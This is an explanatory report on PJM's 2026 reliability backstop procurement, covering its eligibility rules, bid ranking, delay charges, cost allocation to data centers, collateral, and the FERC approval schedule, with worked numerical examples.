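Pennsylvania wanted a strict definition of new supply. In February comments published by PJM, Governor Shapiro's office warned against "shell games" in which existing plants qualify as new. Maryland's consumer advocate also feared that PJM would just reshuffle the capacity it already had. If PJM gave a long-term contract to a plant that already sold its capacity in the regular auction, customers could pay more while the region stayed as short of power as before.

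PJM wrote its tests to prevent this. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the June version of the plan, requires a power plant or battery to add new equipment and raise the maximum output its site can send to the grid. It also needs new capacity interconnection rights, which entitle a plant to deliver a set amount of capacity through its grid connection. A developer can instead take over the rights of a plant that has closed, or whose owner had announced its closure by April 10, the day PJM released the plan. The cutoff date keeps owners from announcing a closure just to win a contract for the replacement.

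The environmental groups NRDC and the Sustainable FERC Project questioned these takeovers in April because replacing an old plant with a new one of the same size adds no capacity overall. PJM's rules address much of this objection. A developer cannot use the rights of a closing plant that has already sold capacity for 2028/2029. PJM therefore did not count the plants being replaced as supply when it calculated the July shortfall, so their replacements help fill it.

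Another rule protects the regular auction. Developers that had told PJM they intended to sell capacity in the July auction can enter the backstop only if they made an offer there and lost. Otherwise, a developer could have skipped a one-year sale at $325, made the shortfall larger, and then asked for a 15-year contract at a higher price.

The exclusion of old plants that would otherwise close is the hardest to defend. PJM also ruled out plants running past their retirement dates under federal emergency orders or special reliability contracts. Vistra's subsidiary Dynegy had called preventing premature retirements critical, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said it should not be a goal. In 2028, a megawatt from an old plant is worth as much as one from a new plant with the same rating, and is far more likely to be available. But PJM would have to judge which owners intended to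 close their plants, and every owner would have a reason to threaten to close. PJM is probably giving up some cheap capacity in exchange for a rule it can enforce.

NRDC and the Sustainable FERC Project supported excluding delayed retirements and relicensing, but asked PJM to reconsider two kinds of upgrade. One is adding a second fuel at an existing plant, which can keep it running when its main fuel is short. The other is installing new equipment that uses spare room in an existing grid connection. For example, a battery at a solar farm can supply power before a winter dawn. It adds dependable capacity but fails PJM's test because the site's maximum output stays the same.

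PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), published in August, lets the battery reduce PJM's target through a private contract but still bars its owner from selling to PJM. The draft treats a switch to a more efficient fuel the same way, though it does not mention adding a backup fuel. Treating the two contracts differently is inconsistent, since the battery does as much for reliability under either. Barring sales to PJM may also exclude projects that could open early because they already have a grid connection.

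Demand response raised a similar question about what counts as new. Calibrant Energy, which develops on-site power systems for businesses, gave the example of a 50 MW site that already offers to cut 25 MW and could invest to offer another 25 MW. Under the August draft, the second 25 MW counts if it comes from a new generator or battery, but not if the owner just agrees to switch off more equipment. Calibrant also wanted PJM to admit sites that had left its demand response program, but the draft requires them to invest in a new generator or battery too.

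For new sites, the company offering the demand response must have signed customer agreements that cover most of the capacity and last the full 15 years. Many businesses will be reluctant to promise in 2027 that they will still cut their power use on request in 2043.

### Which plants PJM would choose first

The shortfall begins on June 1, 2028, but PJM will accept plants due to open as late as June 1, 2032. The April call set the deadline at June 1, 2031, and PJM extended it in May so that it could turn to slower projects if there were not enough early ones. All the contracts end in 2043, so a plant that opens on the last permitted day gets an 11-year contract instead of a 15-year one.

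Few new power plants will be ready for the first year. PJM Inside Lines gives May 10, 2027, as the date for results under the amended plan, less than 13 months before the shortfall begins. The July schedule would have given winners 18 months. Recent construction has also been slow. Utility Dive reported that 4.8 GW of new generation started operating in 2024, but only 2.1 GW in 2025 up to early October. Of the roughly 44 GW that PJM then listed as current construction projects, only 11.3 GW was under construction or partly in service. The best candidates for 2028 are therefore demand response, restarts, upgrades and plants that developers are already building.

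In April, PJM planned to choose the cheapest projects first. NRDC and the Sustainable FERC Project asked how it would decide between a cheap project that left a shortage for a year or two and a more expensive one that did not. PJM settled this in May by ranking bids by the first delivery year they offer, and by price only within each year. Suppose it needs 1,000 MW and receives four bids:

| Plant | Accredited capacity | Opening date | Price per MW-day |
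|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 MW | June 2028 | $540 |
| B | 400 MW | June 2029 | $500 |
| C | 300 MW | June 2029 | $560 |
| D | 300 MW | June 2032 | $350 |

PJM takes A, then B, then C, at an average of $530. Under the April method it would have taken D, B and A, at an average of $467. The new method gives the region 300 MW three years sooner, but once all the plants are open it costs customers about $23 million more a year, or about $253 million over the 11 years of D's contract.

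The $555 limit on the average price does not prevent this, since $530 is below it. Putting the opening date first makes sense for a purchase meant to cover 2028/2029. But PJM could have given early plants a fixed price advantage instead, which would have limited how much customers pay for speed.

### Holding developers to their dates

Ranking by date also rewards developers for being too optimistic. A developer who promises 2029 will beat one who promises a more realistic 2030, whatever their prices. PJM tries to prevent this by checking evidence before it ranks the bids and by charging developers for delays.

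The August draft makes the April list of evidence more precise. A signed option on the whole site is enough to show site control, but financing talks must have gone beyond the preliminary stage. The comparable project must date from the last ten years, or five for storage, and can be the work of an affiliate or the construction contractor. Gas developers also need at least a notice or statement that the pipeline serving the plant will have enough capacity.

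Other requirements are weaker. A developer does not need any permits yet, only a credible plan for getting them. The June version required evidence that the developer had bought major equipment or signed an agreement to acquire it. Under the August draft, a schedule of expected orders seems to be enough. This lets in projects at an earlier stage, but PJM must rely more on its own judgment of whether a schedule is realistic. In the October amendment, PJM also dropped the site requirement for bids from projects it was already studying, and gave bidders more time to correct their paperwork.

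For 100 MW at $500 per MW-day, the 20 percent charge for opening late is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. PJM cancels the contract after three years of delay, and bidders must post enough cash or bank guarantees to cover the charge until then:

0.2 × $500 × 100 MW × 365 days × 3 years = $10.95 million

The charge looks small relative to the contract. If a developer wins by promising 2029 but opens in 2030, the remaining 13 years of capacity revenue are worth about $237 million, and the charge for the lost year is about 1.5 percent of that. A developer who has also sold the missing capacity in PJM's regular auctions could face separate penalties there. Even so, the evidence is likely to do more than the charge to discourage developers from promising dates they can't meet.

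PJM had considered requiring more collateral. For a 100 MW bid at $400, the requirement was about $15.5 million in its April example and about $21.4 million in its June example, but it is $8.8 million under the July formula. Lower collateral makes it easier for small developers to compete, but it also makes it cheaper to abandon a project. NRDC and the Sustainable FERC Project had asked whether canceling contracts after three years would amount to a "stop loss" for developers. It largely does, because the backstop charge on a plant that never opens ends after the third year. A plant promised for June 2032 could still be unfinished in 2035, seven years after the shortfall began.

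Until June, PJM planned to drop the delay charge when connect and manage ended. In July, PJM decided to tie the charge to the plant's opening instead, so it does not depend on the curtailment plan that FERC mostly rejected in October.

PJM still waives the charge if late grid upgrades are the only reason for a delay. This is fair to developers, who do not control the transmission owners' work. But the two environmental groups wanted PJM to waive the charge only when the upgrades were unexpectedly late, and to reject bids when it already knew the lines would not be ready.

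### Why winners stay in the ordinary queue

PJM ruled out a special connection track for winners in each version of the plan. Such a track would have put them ahead of other projects, including some that might open sooner. The Sierra Club had warned in February against using the backstop as a fast track. It also called the shortfall "primarily an interconnection failure" and wanted PJM to exhaust other ways of getting waiting projects built before signing long-term contracts. But the queue is only part of the problem, because many projects have stalled after PJM finished studying them.

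Developers can bid even if PJM has not started to study their projects. Those developers must use independent analysis to estimate the cost of grid upgrades, and pay anything above the estimate themselves. This protects customers from higher bills but makes developers more likely to withdraw. If a 100 MW project unexpectedly needs $30 million of upgrades, its developer may prefer to lose the $11 million of collateral. NRDC and the Sustainable FERC Project raised this problem in April and asked whether a developer who withdrew would still have to pay for the upgrades.

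PJM has separate programs for faster connections, and a project does not need a backstop contract to use them:

- **The Reliability Resource Initiative** was a one-time program that FERC approved in February 2025. It added up to 50 projects to a group that PJM was about to study, according to the American Public Power Association's *FERC Accepts PJM Proposal Tied to Interconnection Queue*.
- **The Expedited Interconnection Track** is for projects that are nearly ready to build. FERC had ordered PJM to report on its plans for such a process by January 19, 2026, as Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation’s Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules* explains.
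- **Replacement service** is for new plants that take over the grid rights of closing ones. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved a separate process in January, in which PJM studies requests one at a time instead of in large groups. Developers can extend their planned opening dates by no more than three years, according to JD Supra's *FERC Accepts PJM’s Replacement Generation Interconnection Process*.

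The third program fits the backstop well, because PJM accepts transferred rights as new if the old plant meets its conditions. For everyone else, problems with an application can lead to removal from the ordinary queue. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* describes how this happened to Oklo, a nuclear developer that applied in April to connect a 750 MW project. PJM identified six deficiencies in May and five more possible ones in June, then removed the project in August. Oklo said it had corrected the first six in time, but FERC rejected its complaint in September. A backstop contract would not protect a winner from losing its place in the same way.

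### Whether the power could reach the shortage

Transmission lines can carry only a limited amount of power into an area. For its regular auction, PJM calculates how much each area might need to import in an emergency and how much the lines can bring in. Suppose an area needs 20,000 MW of capacity, has 14,000 MW of its own and can import 5,000 MW, which leaves it 1,000 MW short. If PJM buys 1,000 MW at the other end of the region, the regional total rises but the area's import limit doesn't, so the area is still 1,000 MW short.

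The area served by Dominion has the highest demand in PJM and limited room for imports. In its April comments, published by PJM, Virginia's energy office calculated that the area would pay almost a third of the cost under the initial targets if nobody signed private contracts. The office feared that if most of the new plants were elsewhere, PJM would be "whole on paper" while Virginia remained short, and customers there would have to pay again for local capacity in the regular auction. The second payment is less of a concern while the whole region pays the capped price, which leaves little room for a local premium, but the risk of a local shortage remains.

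PJM chose to buy for the region as a whole because the shortfall is regional. It also said it lacked the data to do otherwise, since it calculates import limits only about three years ahead and the contracts last 15 years. It expects its connection studies to ensure that new plants can deliver power to the regional grid, and its annual transmission plan to address local bottlenecks as demand shifts.

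The argument about data is only partly convincing. PJM cannot know the limits for 2043, but it had to estimate them for 2028/2029, the year the purchase is meant to cover. It could have used those figures to favor early plants in the areas with the tightest limits. But fewer projects would then compete in each area, which could raise prices, and a new transmission line might later make the restriction unnecessary.

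PJM requires developers of plants outside its territory to show that they can get firm transmission to its border and have reserved service inside it. A plant within PJM does not have to show that its power can reach Virginia or any other area that is short of supply.

NRDC and the Sustainable FERC Project suggested charging each utility only for capacity that could serve its area. They also wanted to return data centers to "connect and manage" if transmission limits kept the new supply from reaching them. Most respondents to the July poll also wanted the new supply near the large loads.

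PJM kept the regional purchase. In its June paper, it acknowledged that large loads in areas without enough deliverable supply would be more likely to lose power in a local shortage, and it told data center companies to consider that risk when choosing sites. But FERC has since rejected most of the plan that would have cut off data centers first, so other customers in those areas may share the risk.

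## Who would pay

Households and other businesses could also pay for the new supply, because PJM cannot bill data centers directly. It charges load-serving entities, and then utilities and state regulators decide how much of that charge each customer pays. Under the terms PJM filed in July, every customer in an area would share the cost unless the local utility assigned it to particular large loads. FERC ordered a closer look at those terms in September, and PJM revised some of them in October.

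### How the charge reaches a customer

When the regular auction pays a plant less than its contract price, someone has to make up the difference. In its July board decision, PJM proposed first dividing the cost among areas, each served by a single utility. Each area's share would be proportional to how much PJM expected its load to grow between summer 2026 and summer 2028, and would stay fixed for 15 years. Utilities that supply themselves outside the auction would pay nothing.

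PJM would then bill the companies in each area (load-serving entities) that supply the customers who made the purchase necessary. It would rely on the local utility to identify those customers and assign each a number of megawatts. Utilities already do something similar for the ordinary capacity bill, which depends on how much power each customer uses at peak times.

The last step depends on the state. Where the utility also sells the power, it would add the charge to its rates with the state commission's approval. In a restructured state, a data center may buy from a competitive supplier, which would pass on the charge under their contract.

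This arrangement follows from federal law, which gives FERC authority over wholesale power sales and interstate transmission and leaves retail sales to the states. In an earlier order on data centers built next to power plants, FERC held that wholesale and transmission matters, including cost allocation, were its responsibility even though states regulate retail sales, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. PJM can charge load-serving entities if FERC approves, because they buy in the wholesale market. But a data center that buys from one of them is a retail customer, and FERC cannot tell a state how to divide the charge between that data center and households.

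The filed-rate doctrine also limits the states' power. Under this legal principle, a state generally has to let utilities recover wholesale costs that FERC has approved. So even if a governor dislikes the purchase, state regulators can protect households from the charge only by making someone else pay it, not by refusing to pass it on.

### What the purchase could cost

PJM would pay an average of at most $555 per MW-day. If it bought the entire July shortfall at that price, and all the plants were open, the contracts would be worth:

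6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days = about $1.38 billion a year

Part of this money would come from the regular auction. The calculations in the table are based on the auction continuing to clear at $325. The table also shows the result for the lowest target that Jefferies analysts considered possible in November.

| | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Total contract value per year | $1.38 billion | $128 million |
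| Paid through the regular auction | $810 million | $75 million |
| Paid through the backstop charge | $573 million | $53 million |
| Backstop charge over 15 years | $8.6 billion | $793 million |

These are upper estimates for an auction price of $325, because some plants will open after 2028 and PJM may pay less than $555 on average.

Only the backstop charge would be allocated according to growth in large loads. The $810 million would be part of the ordinary capacity bill, which all customers in the auction share according to their peak demand. Even if utilities assigned the whole backstop charge to data centers, it would cover only about 41 percent of the contract value. Data centers would share the rest with all other capacity customers, so they would pay for only part of the backstop. Existing customers would get something for their money, since a shortage puts their own supply at risk.

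The charge also rises when capacity gets cheaper. If the auction price fell to $200, the backstop charge for 6,831 MW would grow from $573 million to $885 million a year. Customers as a whole would still be far better off, because the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July would cost $6.3 billion less. But the higher charge would offset part of the savings for the customers who pay it.

For a data center running around the clock, $230 per MW-day is just under one cent per kilowatt-hour, probably too little to stop a company from building one. But for a 500 MW data center it adds up to $42 million a year, enough to make the company care how its utility assigns the cost.

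### If the utility does not assign the cost

In July, PJM included a default for utilities that reported no obligations. The default would divide the charge for a utility's area among all customers there, not just large loads, in proportion to their peak demand. PJM acknowledged that without state rules for charging data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned".

Suppose an area has a peak demand of 20,000 MW, including 2,000 MW from new data centers, and has to pay for 2,000 MW of backstop contracts. If the contract price is $555 per MW-day and the auction price is $325, the area is charged the difference, which comes to about $168 million a year.

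| Customer | If the utility assigns the cost to new data centers | If it assigns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW data center | $42 million a year | $4.2 million a year |
| All new data centers | $168 million a year | $17 million a year |
| Household using 4 kilowatts at the peak | nothing | $34 a year |

The default reduces the data centers' bill by 90 percent. The cost to a household is modest in this example but would be higher in areas with more data center growth relative to other demand.

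PJM had a good reason to include a default, because a developer cannot finance a plant if the payments depend on 13 states and the District of Columbia finishing their rules on time. But this default favors data center companies whenever a state is slow. PJM could have made the charge follow large-load growth within each area as well, although it would have needed information about individual customers that only utilities have.

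In May, PJM's board urged the states to write rules quickly to protect residential customers, according to Energy Central. The publication noted that nobody yet knew how to confine the costs to the largest technology companies.

The July terms also gave utilities a reason to avoid naming data centers. Once a utility reported an obligation, the customer's load-serving entity would have to post $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral, or $750 million for a 500 MW data center. If the utility reported nothing, PJM would not automatically require that collateral, though it could still demand security from a company it considered an unreasonable credit risk. A cooperative that was both the utility and the load-serving entity could therefore avoid posting this collateral by letting all its customers share the charge.

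### State rules for charging data centers

Some states had already approved special rates for data centers before PJM proposed the backstop. Their main concern was that a utility might build expensive equipment for a customer that never arrived or used much less power than it had requested.

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved such a rate for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from the cost of new grid equipment. But Ohio is a restructured state, so AEP Ohio's data center customers can buy power from other suppliers, which receive the capacity bill. The minimum payment to AEP Ohio would not by itself make a data center pay the backstop charge.

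Virginia is closer to having a workable system. In November 2025, its State Corporation Commission created a separate rate class for Dominion customers that use at least 25 MW. Beginning in 2027, new customers in this class sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 60 percent of the generation and 85 percent of the transmission and distribution they contract for. Dominion normally sells these customers their power, so it could collect a backstop charge from them if the commission agreed. The rate class does not cover data centers served by Virginia's cooperatives.

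Pennsylvania's utility commission adopted a voluntary framework for large-load rates in April 2026, PA Environment Daily (2026) reported. PPL, one of the state's large utilities, told PJM in May that it still had no way to charge backstop costs to large customers.

The evidence for the other states is less specific. The utilities that answered PJM's legal questionnaire lacked the tariffs they needed, but their states may still have had data center rates. A state can have strict rules about who pays for a substation but none about who pays for a 15-year capacity contract.

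Even a state with a suitable tariff would face two problems. The backstop contracts run until 2043, so a data center that signed a 12-year agreement in 2028 could leave three years before they ended. And a data center that canceled before opening would never receive a regular power bill. The state would need to require an exit payment, or security in advance, to cover the data center's share.

The registry of large loads that PJM's board ordered in July could help regulators check whether a utility had left out a data center. According to GridBeyond's *PJM board directs FERC filing on reliability backstop procurement*, PJM would share the data with the organizations that needed it, and with the public where confidentiality rules allowed. But the registry would not authorize a utility to charge a data center a different rate.

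### How a data center could avoid the charge

A data center company can reduce the amount PJM buys by signing its own contract for new supply or agreeing to cut its use when power is short, but its own bill may not fall accordingly. If the utility assigns the charge to large loads, it can exempt a data center that has arranged its own supply. But under the July default, everyone pays according to peak demand, so the 500 MW data center in the example would still owe $4.2 million a year on top of the full price of its private contract.

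The default therefore makes waiting for PJM more attractive than signing a private contract. If the data center signed a private contract for 500 MW on the same terms as the backstop, it would pay the full $42 million difference between the contract price and the auction price. If it waited for PJM to buy the capacity and the utility did not assign the cost, it would pay a tenth as much. Companies might still prefer a private contract for other reasons, such as a fixed energy price, but the July terms gave them little financial reason to sign one.

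Connect and manage was meant to provide that encouragement, since a data center without its own new capacity might lose power before other customers did. PJM dropped mandatory curtailment in June but filed a stronger version of the rule in August. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes the August version as part of a package that also included the backstop, faster grid connections and changes to PJM's markets and governance. PJM would also have excluded these data centers from the regular auction, giving them much more reason to pay for new capacity themselves instead of waiting for others to do so.

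FERC's October ruling removed most of this pressure. Howland reported that the rejected parts included the "bring your own new capacity" rules, which tied protection from curtailment to having a private contract. A company without a contract may now get much the same service as a competitor that signed one partly to get firm service.

More therefore depends on the backstop charge, but it is a weak substitute. It costs less than a cent per kilowatt-hour even when the utility assigns it in full, and a tenth of that in the default example.

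PJM made a different proposal in November, which was to study requests to connect large loads and power plants in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Other grid operators' proposals dealt with flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and cost transparency. A joint review could make it easier to connect a data center along with a new plant, but faster studies alone would not make a company bring one.

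### What FERC accepted and what it questioned

FERC's September 29 order left most of the backstop intact. The paper hearing covered only cost allocation, the charges for transmission owners that leave PJM, and the collateral that load-serving entities must post.

Troutman Energy Report (2026) explains that FERC also opened a proceeding under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, but encouraged PJM to bypass the hearing by filing a new proposal under section 205. Under section 206, FERC must find that an existing rule is unjust or unreasonable before imposing a replacement. Under section 205, PJM writes the new rule and FERC decides whether it is acceptable. PJM took the section 205 route in October. It is usually faster and gives PJM more control over the result.

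The Department of Energy supported FERC in what Utility Dive called a rare filing. According to the department's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), FERC had recommended revised rules for "appropriate cost allocation and other reforms". The department wanted large users to pay for new generation and infrastructure without subsidies from households and other businesses. It also asked for accurate, transparent demand information and for large users to be free to build, bring or buy their own capacity. Deputy Secretary James Danly said the reforms would prevent "unjust cost shifts onto existing customers".

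The department also argued in its filing that PJM should be able to "continuously track" whether a project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", to help assign costs to the customers responsible (quoted in Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This would be a considerable change from the July plan, which used a January 2026 forecast to fix each area's share for 15 years.

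### The new division among areas

PJM's October amendment partly addresses who would pay. PJM Inside Lines reports that each area's share will depend on the growth in its large loads from the actual summer peak of 2026 to the forecast for 2028/2029. Before bidding opens, utilities must report the growth they consider firm.

Suppose a region has only two areas. PJM's January forecast shows large loads growing by 1,500 MW in area A and 500 MW in area B, and PJM wants to buy 2,000 MW. Companies then cancel 1,000 MW of data centers in A. Under the July method, A would still pay for 1,500 MW, because its share is fixed at 75 percent. Newer figures would show 500 MW of growth in each area, so the two would split the cost evenly. PJM also plans to recalculate the total. A 1,000 MW drop in the forecast peak lowers the shortfall by about 940 MW, to 1,060 MW, so each area would pay for about 530 MW.

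Recalculating the total matters as much as recalculating the shares. If PJM changed only the shares and still bought 2,000 MW, cancellations in A would force customers in B to pay for 1,000 MW, twice as much as before.

The amendment gives utilities an incentive to report cautiously. A utility that leaves out a doubtful data center reduces its own area's bill. If the data center opens anyway, PJM will have bought too little power, and the whole region will be short. PJM can check the figures against its other information about large loads, but deciding what counts as "firm" will require judgment, at least where a project has some contracts but not others.

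Newer information also solves the problem only when companies cancel projects before the purchase. Afterward, PJM owes the plants their money whatever happens to the data centers. If a company canceled a 500 MW project in the earlier example, either the other new data centers would each pay a third more to cover its $42 million share, or all the area's customers would split it. The tracking that the Department of Energy wanted would show that the project was gone but would not cover its share. An exit fee under a state tariff could recover money from the company that canceled.

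PJM's announcement of the amendment gives more detail on how the cost would be divided among areas than among customers. PJM says it intends to allocate the cost to the large loads responsible, but state regulators would still have to approve the retail charges that do this.

### Collateral for 15 years of charges

Under the July collateral requirement of $1.5 million per megawatt, load-serving entities would have had to post about $10.2 billion for 6,831 MW, almost 18 times the annual backstop charge in the earlier calculation. Bidders offering new plants at $555 had to post only about $122,000 per megawatt, or roughly $830 million for the same capacity.

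PJM seems to have wanted security for nearly the entire contract. Security of $1.5 million per megawatt, spread over 15 years, comes to $274 per MW-day, which would cover the full backstop charge on a $555 contract as long as the auction price averaged at least $281. PJM could lower the requirement as the remaining obligation shrank.

If a load-serving entity failed to pay, PJM would charge the shortfall to the others paying for the backstop. Suppose one that owed $40 million of a $573 million annual bill defaulted and had posted no collateral. The others would pay about 7.5 percent more, and they would have no control over whether a competitor had chosen reliable customers.

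But collateral costs money even if nobody defaults. A supplier might use a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the supplier does not. If the bank charged 1.5 percent annually, a $750 million letter for a 500 MW data center would cost about $11 million a year, more than a quarter of the backstop charge. A large utility might be able to get that much credit, but many competitive suppliers probably could not. They would have to ask the data center for collateral or turn it away.

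In October, PJM proposed a lower, uniform rate and revised payment terms, PJM Inside Lines reported. This should make it cheaper for a utility to name the data centers in its area, but other load-serving entities would bear more of the loss if one failed early in the contract, before much of the obligation had expired. The companies that most want low collateral could also be the most likely to default.

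### Leaving PJM before the contracts end

A transmission owner can leave PJM and take its territory into another market. PJM pointed out in July that an owner could do this after PJM had bought 15 years of capacity for its area, and cited a 2008 FERC precedent that a departing owner must pay for capacity PJM has already bought for its load.

Under the July terms, a transmission owner whose area was a net buyer had to pay its remaining share before leaving PJM. For an area responsible for 1,000 MW with ten years of contracts remaining, the full contract value at $555 per MW-day is about $2 billion. If the owner owed only the difference from a $325 auction price, it would pay about $840 million. PJM's term, "remaining notional value", suggests the larger figure. PJM would credit the payment to the new large loads that stayed, to offset their higher costs.

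Different rules applied to a transmission owner that left PJM and took more backstop generation with it than load. If possible, PJM could keep using the plants through a pseudo-tie, which treats a plant outside the region as if it were still inside, and the departing owner would pay for the arrangement. Otherwise, the owner had to pay the rest of the contract value in advance or take over the payments. Without such a rule, a developer could lose a 15-year contract because the local transmission owner decided to leave PJM.

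The terms for net buyers created the same problem as the original plan to charge utilities. In a restructured state, the transmission owner does not sell power to the data center and had not been paying the data center's backstop charges, but it would owe years of them if it left PJM. PJM said the owner could try to recover the money from large loads but did not explain how.

In October, PJM made load-serving entities responsible for the rest of their charges if they leave. The companies that owe the charges would therefore also owe the exit payment, but the payment would depend more on their finances. A competitive supplier has fewer permanent assets than a transmission company and may leave because it is failing, which is when PJM would have the most trouble collecting. The lower collateral rate somewhat increases that risk.

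In November, Howland reported ICF's view that the revised plan reduces utilities' risks. That is easy to believe for a utility that owns only the wires, since PJM no longer wants it to guarantee a data center's payments when the data center leaves the region. A utility that also sells power gains less. It benefits from the lower collateral rate but still needs its state commission to let it collect the charge from the right customers.

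## The schedule and the federal approvals

The dispute over who would pay also determined when PJM could buy. In April 2026, PJM planned to open the central procurement in March 2027. Under federal pressure, it changed the date to September 2026, then back to March 2027 after FERC questioned how it had divided the costs.

| Step | April plan | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing at FERC | early June 2026 | July 31, 2026 | October 29, 2026 |
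| Matchmaking | September 2026 to March 2027 | from August 2026, for six to nine months | continues alongside |
| Bidding opens | March 2027 | September 30, 2026 | March 1, 2027 |
| Bidding closes | – | October 21, 2026 | March 28, 2027 |
| Final target | – | – | April 28, 2027 |
| Results | – | by December 2, 2026 | May 10, 2027 |

### The federal case for speed

FERC's commissioners had been impatient since the first shortfall. In December 2025, Commissioner David Rosner called the shortfall "unacceptable" and wanted PJM to file new rules "without further delay", Utility Dive reported. A month later, the White House and the governors set their September deadline. PJM and its members were still working toward it in February, according to RTO Insider's *connect and manage* (2026).

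On April 8, Mills (2026), then PJM's interim chief executive, wrote that the board looked forward to carrying out the purchase "later this year". Under the plan PJM released two days later, only the matchmaking would start in 2026. The White House and the governors had asked for an auction.

FERC Chairman Laura Swett said on April 16 that she was "a bit perplexed" by the six months of private negotiations, Utility Dive reported. She pointed out that PJM's board had told staff in January to "accelerate and execute" a purchase, and called 2026 a "make it or break it year for the market". She also said an auction in 2027 "does not fit" what the governors and the White House wanted, according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*.

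Commissioner David LaCerte called the situation "dire" and said he would not be surprised if major utilities were talking about joining another grid operator. He had some grounds for this, since by July American Electric Power had said it was open to leaving PJM and Governor Shapiro had threatened to take Pennsylvania out (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026, *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction*).

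Rosner made a more economic argument in late April, when FERC approved the extension of the price collar. He wrote in a concurrence that extending the collar without other changes would make PJM's situation "more challenging". A cap protects customers but also limits the income that might persuade someone to build a plant, so PJM needed another way to get plants financed soon, and Rosner cited the backstop. He did not ask for a particular date. He also put part of the responsibility on the states, because they control where plants and power lines can go and can order utilities to obtain new supply.

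On May 12, Swett told PJM's annual meeting in Baltimore that the region was at the center of a global race in artificial intelligence. She said she had "great appetite for aggression" when the country's future was at risk, and announced a July conference on how PJM makes decisions. She said that if PJM could not run its markets, plan its grid and keep the power on across such a large territory, perhaps it had "grown too big to function", according to Argus Media's *FERC chair questions PJM's ability to function* (2026).

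The race in artificial intelligence is a weaker reason for an early auction than the risk of blackouts. PJM's board had already declined to limit new data centers, so they could connect with or without the purchase. An earlier auction would have given developers more time to build. Under the July plan, they would have known the results by December 2, 2026, about five months sooner than they will now. Five months matter little for a gas plant due in 2031, but they could determine whether a battery or a restarted plant is ready by June 2028.

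### PJM's case for private contracts first

PJM wanted private contracts to come first because a data center that signs one takes on a cost that PJM would otherwise spread among its load-serving entities. The more companies signed, the less PJM would have to buy for 15 years on everyone's behalf. An early auction could also weaken the private market, because a developer with a binding bid cannot offer the same plant to a data center.

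The states also needed time. On May 5, Mills (2026) reminded the governors that they had promised in January to make data centers pay. He wrote that PJM thought the costs might fall on other consumers if states had no rules in place. He added that uncertainty about the costs could provoke protests at FERC and discourage companies from taking part. Consumer advocates filed such a protest in August.

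The later cuts in utilities' forecasts are the best argument for waiting, although PJM could not have known about them in April. Suppose PJM had bought the full 6,831 MW in the fall of 2026 at its maximum average price, but only 630 MW was needed, the lowest figure Jefferies analysts considered possible. With the regular auction at $325 per MW-day, load-serving entities would have paid about $520 million a year in top-ups for capacity that wasn't needed. The loss would be smaller if the data centers were delayed rather than never built.

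But PJM's first schedule also had a serious weakness. Data centers would sign private contracts mainly to avoid connect and manage, and PJM had not finished writing the connect and manage rules. Six months of negotiations would have been of limited use if buyers did not know what they would gain by signing.

### Why PJM moved the auction to September

PJM's board changed the schedule on May 19, a week after Swett's speech. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that waiting until 2027 would pose "a heightened reliability risk" because demand from large loads was growing so fast, Acharya reported. She said companies could still sign private contracts to serve growth in later years.

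The board also merged the consultations on the backstop and on connect and manage. It had concluded that the two were too closely linked to discuss separately, since a data center that took part in the backstop was supposed to avoid curtailment. According to Utility Dive, the board acknowledged that private deals needed certainty about the curtailment rules, and that requests for FERC to reconsider its decisions, followed by lawsuits, might delay that certainty until "sometime" in 2027. If PJM had kept the two phases in sequence, the auction would have waited for private contracts while the companies waited for the curtailment rules.

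This is a good reason to run both at once. The reliability argument was less new, because PJM had known about the growth in demand when it chose March 2027. Jefferies analysts said they were "not surprised" by the quick response to Swett's criticism, and federal pressure probably explains much of the timing. The board also wanted to finish the emergency purchase sooner and return to reforming the ordinary market.

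In its letter, the board still promised "discrete time for bilateral contracting", according to New Project Media's *PJM to expedite emergency backstop procurement*. But PJM's consultant expected the first matches in late August, so buyers and sellers would have had only about a month to negotiate before bidding in the auction opened on September 30.

### From the consultation to the FERC filing

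PJM used a process called the Critical Issue Fast Path, in which staff and members present competing plans over four stages and the board makes the final decision. Under Mills' April 8 timetable, PJM would present its plan on April 16 and 17, others would present theirs on May 4 and 5, and members would vote on May 27. PJM would file the result at FERC in early June.

Adding connect and manage made the consultation longer. PJM turned the May 27 meeting into another discussion session, held two more on June 10 and 11, and moved the final stage to June 30. PJM had brought the auction forward by about five months but postponed the filing by nearly two months. This left two months between the filing and bidding, compared with almost four if PJM had filed in early June.

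At FERC's conference on July 23, Peter Lake of the White House's National Energy Dominance Council said the administration wanted PJM to succeed but would "not tolerate continued failure", Tamborrino and colleagues reported. Swett gave PJM's members until the end of September to agree on reforms to how they make decisions, and said FERC would otherwise use its full legal authority to impose them.

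Four days later, the board chose the plan that PJM would file. Members had voted for a different design, but their vote was advisory. The board can file on its own in reliability matters, but it needs broader support from members to change some other rules, such as those for the energy market. In its letter, PJM said it had to take "timely action within its control". The board attached a list of 13 letters it had received during the consultation, including some from governors, state legislators, public power companies and utility commissions.

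PJM filed the plan on July 31, and ElectronEconomics (2026) gives the docket number as ER26-3380. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM scheduled the related curtailment filing for August 7. While FERC collected public comments on the backstop, PJM walked prospective bidders through its draft manual on August 10 and held a training session on September 14. It was preparing to open bidding as soon as FERC approved the plan.

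### What FERC can do with a filing

PJM filed its plan under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which covers changes that a utility or grid operator proposes to its own rates and rules. It had to show that the plan was just and reasonable and did not unduly discriminate among customers, but not that the plan was better than alternatives such as the one PJM's members preferred.

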